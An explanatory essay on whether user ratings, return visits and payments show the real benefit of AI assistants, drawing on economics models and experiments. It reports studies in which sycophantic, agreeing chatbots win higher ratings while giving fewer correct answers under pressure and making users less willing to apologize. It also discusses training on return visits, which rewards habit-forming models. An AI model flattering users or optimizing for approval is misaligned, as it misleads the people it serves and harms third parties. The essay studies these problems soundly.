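Economists who infer people's welfare from their choices assume that people choose what is best for them by their own standards. There is a good case for this assumption. A tenant who has used the same assistant for a year to write letters to her landlord knows whether the letters worked, how much time they saved and how much she minds the tone. She bears the consequences of her mistakes, so she has a reason to correct them. Researchers and companies that overrule her replace her judgement with their own, and they have interests and blind spots too.

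Consistent choices, which Samuelson required, don't show that people choose what benefits them, because someone who picks the same harmful option every time is also consistent. A person may use an assistant only out of habit, or because it came with her phone. She may also lack information. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the correct answers followed an assistant that was always wrong about as often as one that was always right.

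Sometimes the harm comes later. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites large field studies in which students mostly did better while they had AI help, for example with homework, but worse in closed-book exams. A student who chooses to use AI every evening may therefore get a worse exam result.

People also act on impulse, and economists have worked out in some detail what that does to the link between use and benefit.

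### How use can rise while benefit falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains a problem with social media using the example of a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might not know whether to refill it, because the guest may love crisps or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl out of reach. The paper models a company that sincerely wants to make its users happy but sees only how long they stay, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

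The model splits a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. She looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos:

- After each item, there is a chance q that her reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- There is also a chance p that the item appeals to her impulsive side, in which case she goes straight on to the next one, whether or not she has had enough.
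- Each item takes time that she could have spent on something else, worth W to her.

She wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and impulse adds another p/(1 − p) after she has had enough. If each item she wants is worth v, then

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = v/(1 − q) − W × session length

The invented figures below set v at 3 and W at 1.

| | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
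|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original product | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| More that is worth seeing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.95 | 5 | 19 | 24 | −9 |

Adding more worthwhile items and making the product harder to put down both lengthen the session from 9 items to 14. A company that measured only session length could not tell the two changes apart, although the first raises the user's benefit from 6 to 16 and the second cuts it to 1. With p at 0.95, the user would be worse off for opening the app. In the model, her reflective side decides whether to open it and can foresee the wasted time, so she quits. Kleinberg and his co-authors use this to explain why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

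Return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions, at least in this model, because a user comes back only if she expects to gain. But a return shows only that the benefit is above zero, since a user who gains 1 comes back just as a user who gains 16 does. If a user opens the app out of habit, her return doesn't show that she benefits at all.

An assistant that ends every answer with a tempting offer of another might raise p as an endless feed does. The comparison is loose because people often bring an assistant a task that has an end. Kleinberg and colleagues also make a value judgement when they treat the reflective side's preferences as the real ones, and someone who enjoyed acting on impulse might disagree.

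The model also assumes that the user knows how much the content is worth to her on average. Asking someone the next morning can reveal that she ate too many crisps, but asking later may not reveal that she took bad advice, because if she never found out it was bad, she may still praise it.

### Better briefs, lower ratings

Kewenig and Tankelevitch's team at Microsoft Research tested whether people appreciate help that makes them work harder. They asked 297 people in the US to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For the first brief, about half of them had planning panels, where they filled in who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to structure it before the AI wrote a draft. The others had the same assistant without the panels, and nobody had panels for the second brief.

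An AI model graded the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as argument and feasibility. The researchers first removed headings and other formatting, because these had affected its scores. Briefs written with the panels scored 0.09 points higher, or 0.29 standard deviations. With that difference, a randomly chosen brief written with the panels would outscore one written without them about 58% of the time. Human graders, who read 107 of the briefs with formatting intact, found a larger advantage of 0.44 points.

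Yet people who had used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the task more demanding.

That rating may have been fair. People with the panels spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and a busy worker might not want to spend 12 more minutes for a slightly better brief. The rating probably reflects this extra time, which the grade leaves out.

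Other benefits appeared only after people had given their ratings. On the second brief, those who had used the panels earlier still scored 0.07 points higher, and this time they took no longer than the others. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, although only about half of the participants came back for that test. Each participant also wrote the first brief with only one version of the tool, so those who used the panels could feel the extra effort but had no brief written without them for comparison.

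### An older comparison from usability research

Designers of computer systems have long had to decide whether to trust users' preferences or their performance. In 1994, the usability researchers Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy pooled 113 comparisons from 57 studies. Users mostly preferred the system they were more efficient with, but not in about a quarter of the comparisons.

Preference has a fairly good record here, probably in part because people notice when a system they are using is slow or confusing. It should be less reliable when the effort is obvious and the benefit is not. Kewenig and colleagues list several examples. Students learn more in classes that make them work through problems than in lectures, but feel that they learn less. Fluent lecturers make students feel they have learned more without improving their results. In early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools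 had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

### Is accuracy unpopular?

Naveed and Fain (2026) report in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that truthfulness was the value people mentioned most in an international survey of what they expect from AI. Naveed and Fain tested how people react to an assistant that puts accuracy first. They compared an OpenAI model's normal behaviour with three versions of it, each given different instructions. One version was told to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The other two were told to agree and reassure, mildly or strongly.

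In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. Then 200 people each discussed three political topics, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one version and rated it on five-point scales. Another 198 people each wrote two e-mails and revised them after feedback from one version. An AI grader scored the e-mails from 0 to 5.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first | Improvement in e-mail score |
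|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Raters found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the unmodified version. But the results don't show that anyone preferred wrong answers, because the political topics had no agreed right answer and the raters never saw the factual test.

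The strongly agreeable version was rated no higher than the unmodified one, although it should have been rated highest if people simply liked agreement. The unmodified model may already have been about as agreeable as people want, since in tests it sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time. Or people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner, since it was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Naveed and Fain say their design can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone.

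The e-mail scores don't settle whether accuracy helped. After adjusting for the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in final quality between the versions. But the margin of error was about 0.15 points either way, and feedback of any kind raised scores by only about 0.3, so one version could have been 50% more useful than another without the study detecting it. The study also measured approval and e-mail quality in different people doing different tasks, so it can't show whether the most satisfied people got the worst help.

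Even a clear effect can be hard to classify as good or bad. People became less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the unmodified one. The assistant may have undermined sound opinions or corrected overconfident ones.

### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that challenge

In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) compared chatbots that agree and disagree with users on a more personal subject. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

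People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the affirming one.

In their ratings, people liked one chatbot more but felt they learned more from the other. That feeling is a self-report, and the lecture studies show that it can be wrong. Longer replies may reflect deeper thought, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves. Neither felt learning nor reply length shows whether anyone handled the relationship better afterwards.

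*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that. Its three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, compared AI replies that endorsed a person's side of a dispute with replies that said the person was in the wrong. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, as the person the forum's users had blamed. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat.

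The figures below show how much higher or lower people scored after an endorsing reply than after a disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined disputes, first experiment | Imagined disputes, second experiment | Real disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that she was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
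| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

According to the study's 2025 preprint, the last row is based on how far people agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened". In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an endorsing reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. Nobody sent the messages, but writing an apology is at least closer to making one than agreeing that one is due.

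Participants described the endorsing AI as fair or objective about as often as the disapproving one. They thought the endorsing AI gave good advice, so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery instead.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was human-written rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the label had no detectable effect on how much the reply changed people's view of the dispute.

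A greater willingness to apologize was probably a good outcome in the imagined disputes, because the forum's users had agreed that the person was at fault. The real disputes were ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for, but the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat their behaviour as unjustified regardless. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, not from endorsement making them less willing. They had considered neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval.

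### When ratings and return visits are wrong together

In the experiments by Hall and Hart and by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the agreeable version higher and were more willing to use it again. If they did go back, a company that compared its ratings with its usage figures would find that the two matched, and might conclude that its ratings were valid. The match would show that ratings predict use, but not whether the advice had helped.

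Behaviour is a useful check on ratings only if the two can mislead for different reasons. Price and habit affect use but not blind votes, so a vote and a subscription are partly independent evidence. But the pleasure of being told one is right can raise both a rating and the wish to return. PRISM-X participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update looked good in a brief live test on both usage and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

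However, willingness to return is only an intention, and it might change over time. A user whose friendship ends may stop asking the chatbot about her quarrels, but only if she connects the loss with its advice. If she is more convinced than before that she was right, she will probably blame the friend.

The friend also bears part of the harm. Even if a user knew everything and never acted on impulse, her choice of assistant would reflect other people's interests only as far as she cared about them. Economists call such harm to others an externality and don't expect market choices to account for it fully.

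### Enjoyment and respect are benefits too

Ratings, like experiments, can measure real benefit and not just pleasure. Being heard and treated with respect is part of what people want from advice. Someone who leaves a conversation feeling humiliated has lost something, even if she learned from it.

In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), some participants called a chatbot that challenged them "snarky" or "rude". One found it strange that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote, and another complained that it was not doing what they had asked. A low rating for such a chatbot may be a reasonable objection to its interfering with a person's own decisions.

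People don't always trust a chatbot more for agreeing with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants' average trust was 5.49 for a chatbot that gave balanced views, 5.17 for one that reinforced their own views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but participants clearly trusted both more than the opposing one. An assistant can apparently present the other side without losing people's trust, as long as it doesn't only argue against them.

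Sometimes the tool people rate higher also benefits them more. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to write about things they were grateful for, an exercise psychologists use to improve well-being. One AI tool suggested the next words as people typed, and the other asked them questions to reflect on. People found the first tool easier to use, and their mood improved more with it.

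But they felt less strongly that the writing was their own. The suggestions did better at lifting someone's mood for an afternoon, but the questions may have been the better tool for making her reflect in her own words, despite their lower ratings. How much people used either tool was more closely related to how they rated the interface than to how much their well-being improved.

Researchers therefore have to choose which outcome to measure, and any choice leaves something out. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether a client accepted the brief, an e-mail got its writer a refund or two friends made up.

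Ratings and choices are more trustworthy when people see the results of the AI's output, and see them soon. For code, repeated use is a good guide, because a programmer soon finds out whether a suggestion runs and can switch to another assistant. For advice about a quarrel, ratings and repeated use are both weak evidence. A user who doesn't apologize never sees what would have happened if she had. The other person in the quarrel neither rates the advice nor chooses the assistant, so a study of such advice would need to ask that person too.

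## How can ratings be made to predict behaviour better?

Survey researchers can seldom observe what respondents go on to buy, so they have mostly tried to change how people answer. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 tests of such corrections. Some are easy to add to a survey, such as a warning or an extra question. Others make an answer binding on the person who gave it.

In about half of the tests, researchers had no real choices to compare with people's answers. They counted a correction as a success if it lowered stated prices, which assumes that those prices were too high. Nobody knows in advance which AI answers raters overrate, so only tests against real behaviour are much use as a guide.

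### Warnings, reminders and second thoughts

The most common correction is cheap talk, which the economists Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor proposed in 1999. Before the survey starts, the researcher describes hypothetical bias, suggests why it happens and asks people to answer as if the choice were real. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* finds that cheap talk significantly reduces overstatement and that corrections in general work better for private goods than for public ones.

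The results are more mixed in choice experiments that used real behaviour as a benchmark. Cheap talk reduced the bias in one food study but didn't remove it. In a study of apples, it reduced the bias for most attributes, but most of these reductions could be due to chance. Another experiment found that cheap talk could make people's choices less consistent.

An AI developer could warn raters that people tend to overrate long or flattering answers. But raters might then mark down a long answer that needed to be long, and there seems to be no published test of whether such a warning makes ratings better predict what people choose and rely on.

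Reminding people before every choice that they can choose "none of these" has a better record, though few studies have tested it. In one test against real choices, the reminder removed or reduced the bias in how people valued a new food's attributes. The equivalent for AI answers is to remind raters before each comparison that they can say they would use neither.

Researchers can also ask people how certain they are and count only the confident answers. In a 1997 study of donations, hypothetical gifts were significantly larger than real ones overall, but not among people who were very certain they would give. There is no agreed way to apply this to choices among several options, and one comparison of three methods found that the wrong one could make the bias worse. Dropping uncertain ratings of AI answers would probably remove some noise, but it would keep the ratings that reward convincing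 errors, because the raters who give them are confident but mistaken.

Giving people more time to think can make their answers better or worse predictors of behaviour. Respondents in health surveys who had longer to think stated values up to about 40% lower. But in a study of payments to improve hygiene in Africa, people who had time to think gave answers that were further from what others later did. Asking people to swear to answer honestly did not change stated values in three of four choice experiments.

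When people want to look good, asking them what others would do may help. A study that compared hypothetical choices with purchases at a grocery store found that asking this way reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. In the earlier example of a quarrel with a spouse, "Which reply would most people follow?" might get a more honest answer than "Which reply is better?"

Researchers have also tried telling respondents that their answers will influence a decision, with mixed results. In a survey about renewable energy, people who believed the survey would affect policy stated higher values, while people who believed they might have to pay stated lower ones. Telling raters that their votes will train a model could therefore lead them to try to steer the model instead of choosing the answer they would use themselves.

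### Why a random price rewards honest bids

The usual way to make a stated price count is to draw the price at random, as Kirk and colleagues did in PRISM-X, and then carry out the purchase. This is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, named after the three researchers who published it in 1964. Suppose the product is a month's access to an AI assistant:

1. The buyer writes down the most she would pay, which is her bid.
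2. A computer draws a price at random between $0 and $10.
3. If the price is at or below her bid, she pays the price drawn and gets the assistant. If the price is higher, she pays nothing and gets nothing.

Say the month is worth $6 to her. The table shows her gain, which is $6 minus the price if she buys and zero if she doesn't.

| Price drawn | She bids $4 | She bids $6 | She bids $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
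| $3 | +$3 | +$3 | +$3 |
| $5 | 0 | +$1 | +$1 |
| $7 | 0 | 0 | −$1 |
| $9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest bid is at least as good as the others in every row. With it, she buys exactly when the price is no more than the month is worth to her. If all prices from $0 to $10 are equally likely, she gains $1.80 on average by bidding $6, and $1.60 by bidding $4 or $8.

A bid that is $1 too high or too low costs her only 5 cents on average, so the mechanism gives people a reason to be honest but little reason to be precise.

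It also reveals only what the buyer thinks the assistant is worth. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows mathematically that the mechanism can fail to recover the values people would hold if they were well informed, because finding out what a product is worth takes effort. Someone who has never used the assistant for her own work can honestly bid far more or less than it is worth to her.

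### Carrying out one of the choices

Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis applies the same idea to choices from a menu by carrying out one of each participant's choices. In a study of snacks, *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, Grewal and Liechty, 2005) used participants' answers to predict their top two choices in a later task. The predictions were right 36% of the time when the choices had consequences and 16% when they were hypothetical.

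Researchers can't always supply every product they ask about, since many of the combinations don't exist. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, needed only one real product, an iPod package. He used each person's answers to infer what she would pay for it, then drew a random price to decide whether she bought it. This substantially improved predictions of purchases. But according to *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments*, the average respondent finds the procedure hard to understand. When several real products are available, that paper proposes inferring how the respondent would rank them and giving her the top one. This simpler method also predicted choices much better than a hypothetical survey did.

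Giving choices real consequences seems to matter more than having people choose from a set of options, since Schmidt and Bijmolt found that conjoint analysis, in which people compare options, had no advantage over direct questions when both were hypothetical.

The simpler procedure would suit ratings of AI answers because the assistants already exist. After a rater compares 30 pairs of answers, a company could infer which assistant she prefers and give her that one for a week of her own work. A careless rater would then risk a week with a worse assistant, rather than just a few turns as in PRISM.

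Researchers could also have raters use the answers they choose. For example, a rater could pick one of two suggested fixes for a broken program, apply it and earn $2 if the program then passes its tests. The money doesn't help her see a hidden mistake, but she learns the result within minutes, so her tenth choice should be more informative than her first.

### What people pay for AI when the money is real

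The clearest evidence that ratings can predict real payments comes from a study of computer games. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had 549 people try games that an AI coding agent had built, some designed by people and others by an AI on its own. Participants bid up to $1 to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plainer version, and a random price decided whether they paid. They also rated the games for fun, creativity, polish and clarity.

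Participants bid an average of 15.4 cents more for a game they rated one standard deviation higher than another. That is a large difference, since the average bid for a human-designed game in an earlier round of the study was 37 cents. The AI's games also received higher ratings and higher bids than those of both amateurs and professionals. This is close to a best case for ratings, because participants had just tried the game, were bidding on one more minute of it and could tell for themselves whether it was fun.

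Karim's *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) found no such link for text. In his experiment, 117 people rated answers from four leading assistants, without knowing which was which, and then bid up to $15 for access to their favourite. Each extra point for style on a seven-point scale was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Karim concludes that users expect good writing by default and won't pay extra for it.

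The data don't establish that. The margin of error allows an effect as high as about $1.80 a point, more than a quarter of the average bid of $6.70. Each participant made only one bid, so the analysis compares people who differ in how strictly they rate and how much money they have to spare. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem by comparing several bids from the same person. Karim also never carried out the purchases, so participants had at best a weak incentive to bid truthfully.

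A third experiment used real payments and found that a label changed ratings but not bids. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the first part of a story by GPT-4. They told half of them that ChatGPT had written it and let the rest believe it was by the author Jason Brown. Participants then bid for the ending with part of a 50-cent bonus and with minutes of typing work. Those who thought an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but average bids differed by only 1.1% in money and 1.7% in time. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but their bids didn't reflect this.

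The experiment was too small to show whether the lower ratings carried over to bids, so the apparent conflict between ratings and behaviour may not be real. In the same experiment, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a bid 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower bids by about 1.3 cents. Judging from the published test result, the margin of error was larger than that, at around 2 cents.

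Real payments can also be a poor guide to what helps. In *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025), 158 students in Japan estimated how much of each of 22 news articles an AI had written, and earned more for better estimates. They could bid up to 500 yen a round for help. Those offered ChatGPT bid about 205 yen on average, and those offered a chat with another student bid about 99 yen. ChatGPT improved estimates no more than the chat with another student did.

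The average bid for ChatGPT didn't fall after students saw, halfway through, how much they had improved with and without help. Fu and Hanaki estimate that students were 226 to 280 yen worse off in rounds with ChatGPT than in rounds without help. The true loss was smaller, because the estimate counts their full bid as the cost, while the price they paid would average about half of it. But a developer who used the bids to measure usefulness would have ranked the two kinds of help wrongly.

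The largest valuations of AI assistants still rely on hypothetical questions. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Users wanted $124.50 on average, but half would have accepted about $11.50. By July, an update by Nguyen, *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total value to US users at $183 billion a year. That total is the average multiplied by the number of users, so any exaggeration in the answers inflates it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name hypothetical bias as a concern and call for checks against real behaviour.

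*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018) made such a check by comparing similar survey answers with experiments in which people had to give up Facebook. For AI, researchers could carry out the deal for one participant in 50, picked at random. The deal would be hard to enforce, though, because search engines and phones now include AI that people use without opening a chatbot.

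Some researchers want to train models on stated prices too. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), labellers stated how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. The paper defends leaving out real payment by citing the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and hypothetical values are not very different. But that analysis also contained extreme, unpredictable overstatements, and a few of those could strongly influence a model trained on amounts.

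### Combining many ratings with a few real choices

Real choices cost much more to collect than ratings. A developer might have 100,000 ratings and only 500 records of what users did with an answer. The simplest way to combine them is to use the ratings to predict behaviour for every answer, measure the average error on the 500 recorded cases, and correct the overall estimate by that amount. This works even if raters and users have different tastes, as long as the 500 are a random sample.

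How much the ratings help depends on r, the correlation between the predictions and behaviour. With a very large number of ratings, n records of behaviour are as informative as n/(1 − r²) records without them. The 500 records are therefore equivalent to about 1,390 if r is 0.8, but only about 595 if r is 0.4, in which case the 100,000 ratings add very little.

Economists fit a single choice model to both survey answers and real choices, assuming that only the scale differs between the two. Haghani and colleagues report that such models mostly predict better than models based on hypothetical choices alone. In a study of smoking, correcting the survey results with real choices substantially changed the forecasts.

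The invented weights below show how this could work for AI answers.

| | Ratings alone | 500 real choices alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Tone | 0.3 | Too uncertain to use | 0.6 |
| Length | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Clarity has twice as much weight in the real choices as in the ratings. If that is because the choices are less noisy, the weight on tone should also double, from 0.3 to 0.6, although the analyst couldn't tell this from the 500 choices alone. She suspects that raters overvalue length, so she estimates the weight on length from the real choices only.

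If she had assumed that length also differed only in scale, the ratings would have far outweighed the choices, because there are 200 times as many ratings. Something similar may have happened in the Japanese rail study by Morikawa and colleagues, where the combined estimate of an hour's value was much closer to the survey's figure than to the figure from real trips.

For the method to work, the analyst has to know which weights to share between the ratings and the choices. If raters care more about tone relative to clarity than users do, the figure of 0.6 is wrong, and 500 choices may be too few for the scale-or-taste test to detect the difference. The ratings and choices also have to come from similar people with similar prompts. Where raters can't tell which answers are accurate, the weight on accuracy has to come from behaviour.

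### A study that would test carry-over

None of the experiments above follows an AI answer from a rating to a real choice and then to a result in the person's life. The tenant with the missing deposit would make a good test, because she has a stake in the answer and the result is a sum of money. Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 tenants whose landlords are withholding a deposit:

1. Each tenant describes her case. Two unnamed assistants each write a letter, and a housing adviser checks that neither would harm her claim.
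2. She rates both letters from 0 to 100.
3. She chooses the one she wants. A computer then gives half of the tenants the letter they chose. For the other half, it flips a coin to decide which letter they get.
4. A week later, the researchers ask whether she sent the letter and compare what she sent with the original.
5. After two months, they record whether the deposit came back, and she rates the letter again.

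The tenant has good reason to choose carefully in step 3, because her choice can only raise her chance of getting the letter she prefers. The coin flip is needed because, without it, tenants who get their choice might differ from those who don't in more than the letter they receive.

The main statistic is the difference in deposit recovery between tenants in the coin-flip half who received the letter they rated higher and those who received the one they rated lower. Ignoring ties, each group will have about 1,000 of the 2,000 tenants. If 46% of the first group and 40% of the second get their deposit back, the difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 10. That would show that the letters tenants rated higher worked better. If both groups recovered 40%, the higher-rated letters could still raise the recovery rate by up to about 4 points, but probably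 no more.

The researchers should make the same comparison for the share of tenants who sent their letter. If tenants send the higher-rated letter more often but recover no more money, ratings predict which letters people send but not which ones help them. The study would also show how often tenants chose the higher-rated letter in step 3. If they did so 95% of the time, collecting real choices would add little to the ratings. Another group should choose without rating first, in case scoring the letters makes people more likely to choose the one they rated higher.

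This design tests whether the letter a tenant rates higher is the better one for her. Testing a leaderboard would take many more people, because it would mean comparing, say, ten assistants by average rating and by the share of deposits recovered. With 400 tenants for each assistant, the margin of error on the difference in that share between any two assistants would be about 7 percentage points.

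### What better evidence costs

Paying 4,000 tenants $15 each would cost $60,000, not counting staff time. The same money would buy 150,000 ratings from raters who earn $12 an hour and take two minutes per rating. The study would also take at least two months, and by then the developer may have replaced both assistants. Starting with code would be cheaper because tests can show within seconds whether it runs, though results from code may not apply to advice.

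To follow people to an outcome, researchers must also collect their letters, addresses and payment records and link these to their ratings. Tenants who refuse may have different disputes from those who agree, which would bias the result. Researchers can measure how much people value some of this privacy. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that identified AI systems with poor data security, again with a random price.

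Better measures of behaviour could also make assistants worse if companies trained on them carelessly. A model trained on which letters tenants choose to send might learn to write angrier ones, because angry letters are satisfying to send. Training on return visits would reward a model for being habit-forming as well as for being helpful. A developer could train on ratings and early choices and keep the two-month results only as a check, so that the model doesn't learn to achieve them in unwanted ways. Those results could still mislead, because they would count a letter as a success if it frightened a landlord into returning money he was entitled to keep.
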